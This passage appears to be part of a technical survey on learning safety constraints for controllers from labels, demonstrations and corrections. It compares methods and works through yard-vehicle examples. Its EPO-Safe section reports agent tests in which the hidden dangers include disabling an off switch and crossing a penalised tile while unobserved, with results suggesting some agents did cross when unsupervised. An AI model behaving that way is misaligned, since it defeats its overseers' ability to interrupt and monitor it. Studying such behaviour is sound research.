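RLSF is given a threshold for how many unsafe steps a controller may take, such as 25, but it has to learn which steps are unsafe. The expert watches a run, divides it into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if any step in it is. RLSF then gives every step the label of its segment, so the only mislabelled steps are safe ones in unsafe segments.

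Chirra and colleagues show that, with enough data, their method, RLSF, treats a step as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Suppose the yard vehicle passes the gate in 6 unsafe segments and 4 safe ones, but the incidents are always caused by a slope further on. RLSF will wrongly flag the gate. It will also flag the slope, because a dangerous step never appears in a segment that the expert marked safe. All its mistakes are therefore false alarms, and a controller that stays within the permitted cost under the learned rule also does so under the real one. The proof requires correct labels and data that cover every state. With wrong labels, a dangerous step can appear in segments marked safe, and RLSF may miss it.

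Shorter segments reduce the false alarms but take more of the expert's time. RLSF reduces the number of requests by sending the expert only runs that contain enough states unlike any the expert has already seen, so requests become rarer as training stabilizes.

In Low and colleagues' comparison, RLSF had fewer violating steps than TraCeS on five of the eight main tasks, and on HalfCheetah and Walker2d it also earned more reward. RLSF had the advantage of knowing the threshold. But the comparison may also have put it at a disadvantage, because they labelled parts of runs by the cost accumulated so far, whereas RLSF is designed for labels that depend only on the steps within a segment.

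### Learning a prohibition from safe runs

Even when no incidents have been recorded, inverse constraint learning can infer limits from recorded runs by identifying rewarding behaviour that an expert avoided. For example, a skilled driver can reveal a speed limit by never exceeding it, even when going faster would help. The method assumes that the expert obeys the limits and performs the task about as well as those limits allow. It usually also assumes that the expert's goal is known.

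*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) describes two main approaches to learning constraints from demonstrations. Constrained inverse optimal control uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that the best permitted behaviour must satisfy. Roughly, any small change that would earn more reward must be blocked by physics or by a constraint. This approach makes good use of a few demonstrations, but it usually requires an exact model of the vehicle. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning doesn't need that model, but it usually lets controllers explore, which may cause violations. ICSDICE, a version that learns only from recordings, avoids this but needs additional data from controllers that may have broken the limits.

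The October 2026 method, CF-KKT, tries to do without both the exact model and the unsafe data. It works as follows:

1. Learn from the expert's runs how the system responds to actions.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from an expert run and vary the actions at random to produce 64 alternatives, which exist only in the learned model.
3. Add up the reward that each alternative earns, plus an estimate of the reward still to come. Keep the alternatives that do better than the expert's own actions.
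4. Train a network to classify the alternatives that were kept as forbidden and the expert's states as permitted, while approximately satisfying the KKT conditions.

Step 3 relies on a simple proof. If an alternative earned more reward than the expert and broke no limit, the expert's behaviour was not optimal. So if the expert was optimal and the model and estimates are exact, any alternative that earned more reward must break a limit somewhere. In practice none of these conditions holds exactly, but on five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% of the selected alternatives contained a real violation.

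CF-KKT learned the constraints on these tasks from about 50,000 recorded expert steps. ICSDICE had the same data plus 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. Controllers trained under the limits from CF-KKT nevertheless had 35% to 97% fewer violations. On a four-legged robot with a speed limit, for instance, the average fell from 87.5 violating steps per 1,000 to 2.8. It was still 74.3 on a two-legged walker, so the learned limits were far from reliable everywhere. (The controllers themselves also trained on the possibly unsafe data, so the method avoids such data only when it learns the constraint.)

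In four mazes with hidden obstacles, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. But the learned area was taken to be the 15% of positions with the highest scores, regardless of the limit the network had learned. The overlap therefore shows that the network gave its highest scores to roughly the right positions, but doesn't show whether the limit it learned was correct.

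Removing parts of the method shows how hard it is to draw that line from safe data. Without the invented alternatives, the learned rule was too lax on four of the five tasks. On the speed-limited robot, it accepted 99% of recorded steps, though only 77% were safe. With only the alternatives, it rejected everything. The full method accepted 68% of the robot's steps, and on all five tasks it accepted a smaller share than was actually safe.

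### What safe runs cannot show

A learner can mistake an expert's habits for limits, as with the cautious driver who keeps a metre away from the loading bay. It can also miss real limits if it gets the expert's goal slightly wrong. When CF-KKT had to learn the reward from data, average violations on one task rose from 15.3 to at least 67.

Safe runs are also silent about limits that the expert had no reason to approach. If tilting never gets the yard vehicle to its destination sooner, a driver will stay level whether or not there is a tilt limit, and the recordings will look the same. The missing limit does no harm while the job stays the same, but it could matter if the vehicle moved to a new route where cutting across a bank saved time. (Whether a learned limit survives a change in the vehicle itself is a question for a later section.)

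Safe drives also cannot show how often a learned rule misses incidents, because they contain none. The rule could accept any number of new safe drives and still have a miss rate as high as 100%.

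## When is a fixed template the wrong assumption?

Every method for fitting thresholds takes the form of the rule as given. If the officer's idea of safety has a different form, no threshold is right, and more labels only pin down the least bad one. The template "speed never above $c$" can fail in at least five ways:

- It leaves out a variable. The officer objects to 3 metres per second with a loaded trailer but not with an empty one, and the logs don't record the load.
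- The limit depends on the context. The officer allows 4 metres per second in the open yard but only 2 near people.
- The officer tolerates a total amount of speeding, but the template forbids every instant of it. In the TraCeS experiments, for instance, a run failed only after more than 25 time steps in violation.
- The timing is wrong. The officer wants the vehicle below 1 metre per second within 3 seconds of the gate alarm and doesn't mind its speed before that. A limit that applies at every moment can't express this.
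- There is an extra hazard. The template in Yifru and Baheri's goal task had room for eight round hazards, so a ninth one, far from the others, would have left at least one uncovered.

### A yard with two speed limits

Suppose the officer's real limits are 2 metres per second near people and 4 elsewhere. Half the runs take place in each setting, and peak speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 5. With a single limit $c$ between 2 and 4, the rule misses the runs near people that peak between 2 and $c$, and raises false alarms on the runs elsewhere that peak between $c$ and 4. The overall error rate is

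$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c-2}{5} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4-c}{5} = 20\%.$$

The $c$ cancels out, so every limit in that range is equally bad overall, no matter how many labels we collect. But different limits lead to very different kinds of mistakes.

| Limit | Overall error | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 0% |

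A wrong template can still err on the safe side. With a limit of 2, it misses no unsafe runs but rejects a third of the safe ones.

How the auditor fits the limit determines which end of the range they reach. The earlier recommendation to set it at the highest peak among the safe runs works if the template is right, because that is the strictest consistent limit and can't cause a miss. It backfires in this yard, where some safe runs took place away from people. The fastest of 59 safe runs therefore peaks at about 3.9 on average, and a limit of 3.9 misses nearly half of all incidents. Setting the limit just below the slowest of 59 incidents puts it at about 2.07 on average, which misses about 2%.

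A dangerous rule can also have a small overall error. If one run in ten takes place near people, a limit of 4 makes the fewest mistakes, misjudging 4% of runs. But all of those mistakes are missed incidents near people, so the limit misses two-thirds of the incidents there.

### How labels can refute a template

If a safe run peaked at a speed of 3.5 and an incident peaked at 2.5, no single speed limit fits both, provided both labels are correct. The limit would have to be at least 3.5 to allow the safe run and below 2.5 to flag the incident.

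In the example, such a contradiction soon turns up. Two runs in five peak between 2 and 4, and at any speed in that range a run is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If $j$ runs peak there, a single limit fits them only when every safe one is slower than every incident, which holds for $j+1$ of the $2^j$ possible labellings. Averaging over $j$, the chance that $n$ random runs all fit some single limit is

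$$0.8^n\left(1+\frac{n}{4}\right).$$

The chance that drives from this yard fit a single limit perfectly is 66% for six drives, 38% for ten and just under 5% for 22. The slower vehicle's six drives in the earlier sections fit a single limit perfectly, but six drives from this yard usually would too.

No number of agreeing labels proves the template, because the runs that would contradict it may be rare. If one run in 100 takes place near people, the auditor needs about 750 random runs for a 95% chance of including an incident that peaks between 2 and 4. Until one appears, a limit of 4 fits every label. The auditor can look for a contradiction much faster by showing the officer two recorded drives with the same peak speed in different surroundings. If the officer accepts one and rejects the other, something besides peak speed matters.

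A plateau in the error rate is another sign that the template may be wrong. When the template and the labels are right, the fitted limit's error on fresh runs keeps falling as labels are added. In this yard, that error settles at 20%. The error on the labels used for fitting starts near zero, because some limit usually fits a few labels, and rises towards 20%.

The limit that contradicts the fewest labels may also vary widely between batches, even large ones. With a correct template, larger batches narrow the range of consistent limits around one value. Here, by the arcsine law, a standard result about random walks, the fitted limit falls within 0.2 of either 2 or 4 about 41% of the time and within 0.2 of 3 only 13% of the time. Two auditors with 10,000 labels each could report limits of 2.1 and 3.9. The fitted limit also depends on the mix of runs, approaching 2 if more than half take place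 near people and 4 if fewer than half do. An auditor can therefore fit the template separately to the morning and afternoon shifts, or to different parts of the yard, and compare the limits.

Finally, the mistakes of a misfitting rule tend to fall into groups. With a limit of 3, every miss happens near people and every false alarm happens elsewhere. Suppose an auditor finds five of each, split exactly this way. If the mistakes were unrelated to context, this split would occur once in 252 times. But an auditor who tries 20 unrelated variables at a 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to explain the errors, so the auditor has to test the new variable on fresh labels.

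### Misfit or mistaken labels?

Contradictions can also come from an officer who makes mistakes, and the two causes can look identical in the speed log alone. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, the officer with two limits rejects half of the runs at every speed, as would an officer who was guessing. The auditor needs to check where the contradictions occur and whether the officer judges the same runs the same way a second time.

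| Cause | Where the contradictions fall | Second verdict on the same run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random slips | At all speeds, even far from the limit | Usually reverses the first |
| Trouble judging speed | Near the limit | May change, but repeats if the replay itself misleads |
| Two limits in one template | Between the two limits | Repeats, and the officer can often say why |

If slips affect 10% of labels at random, the officer should reverse about nine out of ten mistaken verdicts on a second viewing. An officer who stands by all ten is probably applying a consistent rule that the template can't express, or watching a misleading replay. A second camera can rule out a misleading replay. Even if the officer can't state the full rule, the auditor can learn which variable to add from a reason such as "There was someone by the gate."

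Once the auditor knows what the variable is, adding it takes only 34 more incidents. By the scenario approach described earlier, it takes 59 incidents to bound the miss rate of a single speed limit at 5% with 95% confidence. It takes 93 if there is one limit near people and another elsewhere, each set just below the slowest recorded incident in that setting.

### Corrections that cut down the possible rules

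*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that is supposed to detect when its own assumptions are wrong. A person watches a robot and nudges it in some direction, such as left or up, before it does anything unsafe. The method uses only the direction of the nudge, not its strength. The person can also press an emergency stop, but the method is meant to learn from the nudges.

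The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, takes the first action and plans again. Its safety rule requires a weighted sum of known features of the plan ξ to stay at or below zero:

$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \leq 0.$$

The features φ are the template, and the weights θ are its blanks. The planner minimises

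$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma\ln(-g_\theta(\xi)),$$

where $J$ is the cost of the task. The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the boundary of the safe region, and γ sets how cautious the robot is.

The program starts with a box that should contain the right weights, and then repeats these steps:

1. It takes the centre of the remaining set as its current guess, $\theta_i$, and the robot follows the resulting plan, $\xi_i$.
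2. The person gives a correction in direction $a$.
3. The program keeps only the weights for which the correction would have improved the plan, and under which the plan was still safe:

$$\langle a, \nabla B(\xi_i,\theta)\rangle \leq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad g_\theta(\xi_i) < 0.$$

Both conditions reduce to linear inequalities in θ, so each correction slices the remaining set with flat cuts. The first cut always passes through the current guess. The plan was already optimal for $\theta_i$, so under those weights a small nudge makes it neither better nor worse. Choosing a central guess therefore removes a large part of the set whichever way the person nudges. (The centre here is that of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set, which is easier to compute than the centre of mass.)

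Xie and colleagues state that each correction removes at least $1/r$ of the volume. If the acceptable weights include a ball of radius $\rho$, the search must then succeed within

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\,\rho^r / V_0\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)} \right\rceil$$

corrections, where $V_0$ is the volume of the starting box and $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions.

The first test was a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, a starting box of side 8 and a target radius of 0.02. The formula gives 16 corrections. (The paper's figure of 17.28 omits the factor of π in the area of a disc.) This is an estimate rather than a strict upper limit, because with two weights a cut doesn't always remove half the area. For example, cutting a triangle through its centre, parallel to one side, can leave five-ninths of it. The method needed an average of 11.8 corrections over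 50 runs, while a comparison method that relied on the size of each correction needed 240. A simulated arm with five unknown weights took 25 to 30.

In those tests, a program that knew the true constraint made the corrections. Fifteen people then tried the method. Each did ten trials in each of two simulated games and five trials on a real robot arm that had to pour water into a sink as it moved.

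| Task | Successful trials | Corrections per successful trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly a drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Reach through a slot with a simulated arm | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pour water with a real arm | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These are small numbers for human feedback, and the people didn't have to label incidents first. But success meant completing the task, which doesn't require the whole constraint to be right. In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone near the gate's top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one. Xie and colleagues say the drone would fail if a new target were below the gate.

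### What the misspecification certificate covers

If the right weights lie outside the starting box, Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining set shrinks towards the edge of the box. The program therefore checks whether its guess after $K-1$ corrections is very close to an edge. If it is, the program reports that the assumed set of rules is probably wrong. They tested this on the pendulum, whose true weights were 0.6 and 1, with a box that stopped at 0.8. The guess moved steadily towards the edge, and the program stopped after seven corrections.

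The proof assumes that correct weights exist somewhere outside the box, so it covers a range that is too narrow but not a template that lacks the right features. If an auditor searched for a speed limit between 0 and 3 when the real one was 4, the guesses would cluster at 3. In the yard with two limits, no single value is correct, inside or outside the range. Suppose the program searches from 0 to 5 in the same way. It tries 2.5 in the open yard, and the officer asks for more speed. It then tries 3.75 near people, and the officer asks for less. The search can only end between 2.5 and 3.75, far from either edge, so the edge check does not detect the problem.

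The formal check also comes too late to help when a rule has many weights. The drone's rule had 20 weights, so $K$ would be 342 even if the acceptable weights filled the largest ball that fits in the starting box. A trial in the game counted as a failure after 25 corrections.

Mistaken corrections are also a problem, because each cut is permanent. Xie and colleagues say they were the main reason for failure in the user studies. In one drone trial, a person wrongly pressed "up" at the start and could never get the drone back on course. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening each cut slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections, but leave both to future work.

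### Searching for the form of the rule

An auditor who distrusts the template can let an algorithm choose the form as well as the numbers. A decision tree, for example, sorts runs by a series of tests. For the yard, the first test could be whether anyone was nearby, followed by a speed test at 2 or 4, depending on the answer. This tree can recover the officer's two limits exactly, but only if the logs record whether anyone was nearby. Neider and Roy cite a decision-tree method for STL by Bombara and colleagues.

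Learning a tree requires more labelled incidents than fitting a fixed template. Suppose the logs contain ten quantities and a tree can test each against 100 values, which allows about 80 billion trees with three tests. By Blumer and colleagues' bound for a finite number of candidates, about 2,800 incidents are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that any tree rejecting all of them has a miss rate of at most 1%. The same bound gives 761 incidents for a single speed limit with 100 possible values and about 6,300 for trees with seven tests.

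Formulas about sequences of events offer even more freedom. Most research on them uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which resembles STL but describes events instead of measured quantities. The simplest algorithm tries every formula in order of size until one fits the labels. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, show that with $s$ kinds of event there are at most

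$$(4s+20)^k$$

formulas of size up to $k$, where the size counts every event and operator. With two kinds of event, this allows about 17 million formulas of size up to 5 and about 300 trillion of size up to 10.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid this growth in every case. Mascle and colleagues prove that finding a formula within a given size is NP-complete for most combinations of operators, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even with a fixed set of two or three kinds of event, the problem is hard once formulas can combine "next" with either "and" or "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or". Bordais and colleagues show that learning LTL formulas becomes easy if one limits in advance how many times operators such as "and" and "until" may appear. A template also sets this limit, because it specifies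 the formula's whole form.

These results concern computing time and don't mean that the officer has to provide an enormous number of labels. In the simple search, the time grows in proportion to the number of labelled traces but exponentially with the size of the formula. The number of labels needed grows much more slowly with formula size, because the finite bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the bound gives about 1,970 labels for formulas of size up to 5 and about 3,630 for size up to 10. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the number of candidates by millions but doesn't quite double the labels. An easy search doesn't guarantee a small label count either, since the grace-period template has only two blanks but an infinite VC dimension.

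All of this requires a size limit because a large enough formula can fit any set of labels. According to Neider and Roy, many solver-based methods guarantee the smallest formula that fits. Some faster searches don't, and neural networks that learn LTL formulas can handle large, noisy datasets but don't guarantee a formula that fits.

Sketches are a compromise between a template and an open search. According to Neider and Roy, the user writes part of the formula and leaves gaps for operators or whole subformulas. In the yard, the auditor could write "if ?, speed at most $a$; otherwise, at most $b$" and let the algorithm find the condition.

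A neural estimator such as TraCeS needs no formula, and it can learn a cumulative allowance that a template like "speed never above $c$" can't express. But as the previous section showed, it usually needs 1,000 or more labelled runs per task and produces a result that an auditor can't read.

### Rules in plain language from one-bit warnings

Language models can write their own safety rules without a fixed template, in a form that people can still read. Gallego (2026) tests this with EPO-Safe, a method described in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. A language-model agent plans a series of actions, and a program marks each step as dangerous or not, without giving a reason. After a few episodes, the model reviews what happened and rewrites a list of at most ten rules. This list is its only memory between rounds, and its weights never change.

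The agent had three rounds of three episodes in each of five small grid worlds. Gallego repeated every experiment three times with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives Claude's median hidden safety score in the last round, with the range in brackets. In the comparison method, the model also rewrote its rules but saw only the visible reward.

| Task | Hidden danger | Score of the safe route | With danger signals | Visible reward only |
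| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner | 43 | 43 (35 to 43) | 35 (35 to 38) |
| Off Switch | Disabling an interruption switch | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a penalised tile while unobserved | 41 | 25 (17 to 41) | 17 |
| Boat Race | Going round the wrong way | 20 | 20 | −10 (−11 to 20) |
| Whisky & Gold | Taking an item that scrambles later moves | 44 | 44 | 44 |

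The method can help when nobody has the right template. In Side Effects, the model inferred that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous but entering it from the west was safe, which a template with one list of forbidden cells couldn't have expressed. After three rounds of five episodes, both models finished every repetition of five office-like tasks, such as migrating a database, without a warning.

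The Absent Supervisor result is weaker than Gallego claims. The paper's text gives a score of 41 for both models, but its table gives Claude a median of 25, with a median of zero warnings. An agent that crosses the penalised tile in two episodes out of three averages 25. It can do this without any warning when the supervisor is present, because the signal fires only when the hidden score is lower than the visible reward, and both then include the penalty. So an episode without warnings wasn't necessarily safe.

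The rules used in the last round came from only six episodes, but each step had its own verdict, so six Boat Race episodes supplied 120 verdicts. In three of the grid worlds, Gallego also tried a single verdict per episode, which led to equally safe behaviour by the last round. The last round tested each set of rules on just three episodes. Even if all three are safe, the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of dangerous episodes is 63%.

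Gallego also added false warnings. When half of all harmless steps triggered one, the average score across the five grid worlds was 85% of its original level, but the effect varied between them. The score in Absent Supervisor fell to 41% when a fifth of harmless steps triggered false warnings. In Boat Race, the score was negative at a rate of 5% but recovered at higher rates. Gallego didn't test missed dangers, which he expects to be worse and which matter more to an auditor.

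The models also already had a lot of background knowledge about these simple worlds, so the results don't show how many warnings they would need in an unfamiliar one. A rule such as "prioritize safety over step efficiency" is too vague to settle whether a recorded run broke it. An auditor would have to freeze both the rule's text and the program or model that interprets it before applying the zero-miss test.

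### When to keep the template

With few incidents, a simple template is often the better choice even if it is probably wrong. A speed limit just below the slowest of 59 incidents keeps its 5% bound on the miss rate even when the template is wrong. For a three-test tree that rejects the same 59 incidents, the finite bound on the miss rate is 38%. The tree's actual miss rate may well be lower, but the auditor can't show that without more incidents.

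The speed limit's low miss rate comes with many false alarms. In the yard with two limits, it rejects nearly a third of the safe runs. The officer may accept this if it only slows deliveries, but if it makes the vehicle useless, the auditor has to add the missing variable or use a more flexible but more demanding search.

A template is also a good choice when something other than the labels justifies its form. If the danger is that the vehicle can't stop in time, engineers can work out from the brakes which quantities matter, and only the number has to come from the labels. Changing the yard can sometimes make a simple template correct. A fence that keeps people out of the vehicle's lanes leaves the officer with one limit instead of two, and the certificate can state that it applies only while the fence is there.

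## Does a specification learned from one controller hold for another?

All the label counts so far, including the 59 incidents for the zero-miss test, depend on future drives coming from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Retraining the controller changes that distribution, often for the worse.

Suppose the slower yard vehicle's learned limit is 3.39 metres per second and the officer's real limit is 3.2. With the old controller, one drive in 1,000 is an incident, and only 1% of incidents have a top speed between the two limits. The rule therefore accepts an incident in one drive in 100,000, and it has a 55% chance of passing the zero-miss test. An engineer then trains a new controller to drive as fast as the rule allows, and its top speed is about 3.35 on nine drives out of ten. The rule now accepts an incident on nine drives out of ten, although neither limit has changed.

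When a learned limit is too loose, training pushes the new controller into the gap between the learned limit and the true one, because it can earn extra reward there without a penalty. A limit that is too strict goes unnoticed, as in Yifru and Baheri's loop, because the new controller stays below it.

The old test still gives some protection if the change is small. Suppose each kind of incident's share of the total grows by at most a factor of $B$ from the old controller to the new one. Then the miss rate also grows by at most a factor of $B$. In the example, incidents between the two limits went from 1% of all incidents to nearly 100%, so $B$ is about 100 and the bound is useless.

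Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, measured a mild case of this. They trained a safety filter, which overrides a robot's actions when necessary, on simulated states labelled by a learned constraint. The robot had no collisions when the states came from the unfiltered controller, but it collided in 2.2% of runs when they came from the controllers of earlier training rounds. They suspect that those states were unlike the ones the robot met in use.

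### The car and the tree

A specification can fail on a new vehicle even if the labels it was learned from were correct and plentiful. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows why this happens with inverse constraint learning, which infers limits from the rewarding behaviour an expert avoided.

In an example from Qadri and colleagues, an expert drives a car through a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit the tree. The backward reachable tube is larger, because it also contains the states from which the driver can no longer be sure of avoiding the tree. A car heading straight for the tree at high speed from 2 metres away is in the tube but not yet in the failure set. Qadri and colleagues prove that the algorithm learns the tube rather than the failure set.

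The argument begins with a lemma about two drivers who have the same goal. One must keep out of the failure set, where the car hits a tree, and the other must keep out of the tube, which also includes every state from which hitting the tree is unavoidable. Both instructions permit the same behaviour, because entering the tube leads to a collision and the tube contains the failure set. They therefore have the same best solutions, so safe demonstrations can't reveal which one the expert was following.

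The theorem then establishes which set the algorithm returns under ideal conditions:

1. A learner trains with no constraint. It earns a bonus for varied behaviour, so it visits every state at least occasionally, including those in the tube.
2. The expert earns the same bonus but has to avoid the tree. By the lemma, the expert never enters the tube, but visits every state outside it at least occasionally.
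3. A classifier learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state $s$ the cost

$$\hat{c}(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state.

4. Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero, so the cost is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite. The states with infinite cost are therefore exactly the tube.

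Real experts don't visit every safe state, and the classifier gives infinite cost to those they skip. In one of Yang and Sibai's simulations, all the demonstrations passed close to an obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked the open space further away as forbidden. Combining demonstrations of many tasks leaves fewer safe states unvisited. The proof also treats a collision as certain once the system is inside the tube, but the tube is defined for the worst possible wind or friction, so an expert might pass through part of it unharmed in good conditions.

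The lemma's reasoning also applies to labels on whole runs. Suppose one officer rejects a run if the vehicle hits something, and another rejects it if a collision becomes unavoidable. As long as the recordings continue to the end, both officers give the same verdicts, so we can't tell the two rules apart by labelling more incidents from the same vehicle. To distinguish them, an officer would have to mark the moment of failure or label runs from a different vehicle.

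### What the experiments found

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and a sluggish version by only 0.7. They collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and calculated the true tube for each version from the known obstacle and dynamics.

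The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from each car resembled that car's tube. The evidence for this resemblance is mostly visual, because the published accuracy scores measure how well the learned regions match the obstacle, not the tubes. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations didn't cover well.

The experiments also suggest why earlier researchers thought they were recovering the obstacle itself. Many of them used agile robots, and a robot that can stop or turn away almost instantly has a tube barely larger than the obstacle. In Yang and Sibai's simplest task, the robot can stop at once, so the tube and the obstacle are identical.

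Learning the tube can be hard even when the vehicle stays the same. On three of Yang and Sibai's four tasks, filters trained on labels from the learned constraint led to collisions in at most 1.8% of runs, close to the results with correct labels. But on a simulated quadrotor, the collision rate was 17.1%, compared with 1.5% with correct labels.

### Lax for a sluggish vehicle, strict for an agile one

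Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 3 metres per second, in a lane too narrow to steer away. A vehicle with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2b$. An agile vehicle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared therefore needs 1.5 metres, while a sluggish one that brakes at 0.75 needs 6 metres.

The rule learned from the agile vehicle forbids being closer to the wall than that vehicle's stopping distance. A sluggish vehicle travelling at 3 metres per second satisfies this rule when it is 4 metres from the wall, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 1.7 metres per second. It doesn't violate the rule until it is 0.67 metres away and still moving at 2 metres per second. The rule is therefore good enough to reject the run from a finished recording, but the violation comes far too late for a monitor that is supposed to prevent the collision.

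The sluggish vehicle's rule is too strict for the agile one. It rejects any run in which the agile vehicle is still moving at 3 metres per second when it is 4 metres from the wall, although the agile vehicle could easily stop in that distance.

Training a new controller under a transferred rule differs from using the rule as a monitor. Qadri and colleagues argue that a sluggish vehicle can safely train under a very agile vehicle's rule. That rule forbids little more than the obstacle itself, and by the lemma the best controller that avoids the obstacle also stays out of the sluggish vehicle's own tube. The sluggish vehicle would learn to brake 6 metres from the wall. This argument relies on training finding the best controller, but Yifru and Baheri's controllers still broke the true limits at the end of training. An agile vehicle that trains under a sluggish vehicle's rule becomes overcautious.

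Qadri and colleagues also say that a moderately agile vehicle's rule would make a sluggish one overcautious. That doesn't seem to follow if the sluggish vehicle just has a smaller range of the same controls. Whenever the sluggish vehicle can stop in time, the moderately agile one could also stop from every point along the way. The sluggish vehicle therefore never enters the moderately agile one's tube on such a run, so a rule against entering that tube wouldn't prevent the run.

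A plain speed limit can depend on the vehicle too. Suppose the officer's limit is 3.2 metres per second because people may step out 3.2 metres ahead of a vehicle that brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. If the vehicle braked half as hard, the safe speed would fall to about 2.3 metres per second. Drives between those two speeds that the officer labelled safe would become incidents, and collecting more labels from the original vehicle wouldn't help.

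As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. They leave this to future work. In the example with the wall, the result would be the same as using the agile vehicle alone, because its tube lies inside the sluggish one's. The method should help more if the vehicles have different strengths, such as good brakes on one and tight steering on another.

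*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition for a learned reward to transfer to any dynamics. The condition requires at least two experts with sufficiently different dynamics. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which dynamics to collect them under. These guarantees are for rewards, so an auditor can't apply them directly to a safety limit.

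### Tests of transfer

Rules about where a robot may go have transferred well between robots. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a constraint that kept a simulated legged robot out of one side of its world also worked for a simple point robot and for the same legged robot with two legs disabled. Both robots performed about as well as an expert. Constraints from two comparison methods led to no violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint.

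Chirra and colleagues transferred a learned cost from a point robot to a legged one called Doggo. The cost depended only on the surroundings because they had left out the robot's own speed and acceleration. In the circle task, Doggo broke the true rule in 0.18% of time steps when it trained under the learned cost, compared with 0.63% under the true cost. In the goal task, its average cost was 37.3 when it trained under the learned cost and 40.9 under the true cost, against a limit of 40. Training under the learned cost also gave a lower reward than training under the true cost, by 26% in the circle task and 17% in the goal task.

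*ILCL*, the method that learns temporal-logic formulas without a template, was tested in new surroundings instead of on a new robot.

| Task | Demonstrations | New environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, with two different rules | 20 for each rule | Different numbers, sizes and positions of coloured regions, in a larger space |
| Wiping a surface | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
| Putting a peg in a shallow hole | 100, with holes tilted by up to 10° | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° either way |

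In each new environment, a new controller was trained under the transferred formula. A run counted as a violation if it broke the true rule at any moment. ILCL had the lowest violation rates of the six methods compared. The five baselines, which included the 2020 method, all had rates above 85.9%, except one baseline on the wiping task, which often got stuck at the start. But ILCL's rate was still 63.3% on the peg task. *ILCL* attributes this partly to counting even brief violations, and partly to a training method that tolerates some violations in exchange for reward.

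A separate check suggests that most of those violations came from the controller rather than the formula. The check used one example formula for each rule. Among runs that obeyed the formula, 1.3% and 18.5% broke the true rule in the two navigation tasks, none in wiping, and 11.2% in the peg task. The learned thresholds were also often close to the true ones. For example, one formula required a distance of 0.205 from red regions when the true minimum was 0.2.

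These results don't contradict those of Qadri and colleagues. The navigation formulas refer to the distance from the nearest region of each colour, so they keep their meaning when the regions move. The simulated navigator also moves by direct velocity commands and can stop at once, so its tube is practically the same as the forbidden region. A real robot arm did insert the peg at three new angles, after four hours of training per angle, but the paper reports no violation rates for that test.

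### Reweighting old labels

Old labels can still be useful after a change, provided the officer would give the same verdict on the same drive. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) calls this situation covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't. The usual correction, which the paper traces to Shimodaira in 2000, gives each old drive the weight

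$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is whatever the verdict depends on, such as peak speed, and $p$ is how common each value of $x$ is among a controller's drives. The auditor estimates the new miss rate by dividing the total weight of the old incidents that the rule accepts by the total weight of all old incidents.

Suppose the auditor has 100 old incidents. Ten peaked between 3.2 and 3.4, and the rule missed five of them. It caught the other 90, which were all faster, so the old miss rate was 5%. Speed logs show that the new controller peaks between 3.2 and 3.4 six times as often as the old one, and above 3.4 just as often. The ten slower incidents therefore get a weight of 6 and the rest a weight of 1. The new miss rate is

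$$\frac{5 \times 6}{10 \times 6 + 90 \times 1} = 20\%.$$

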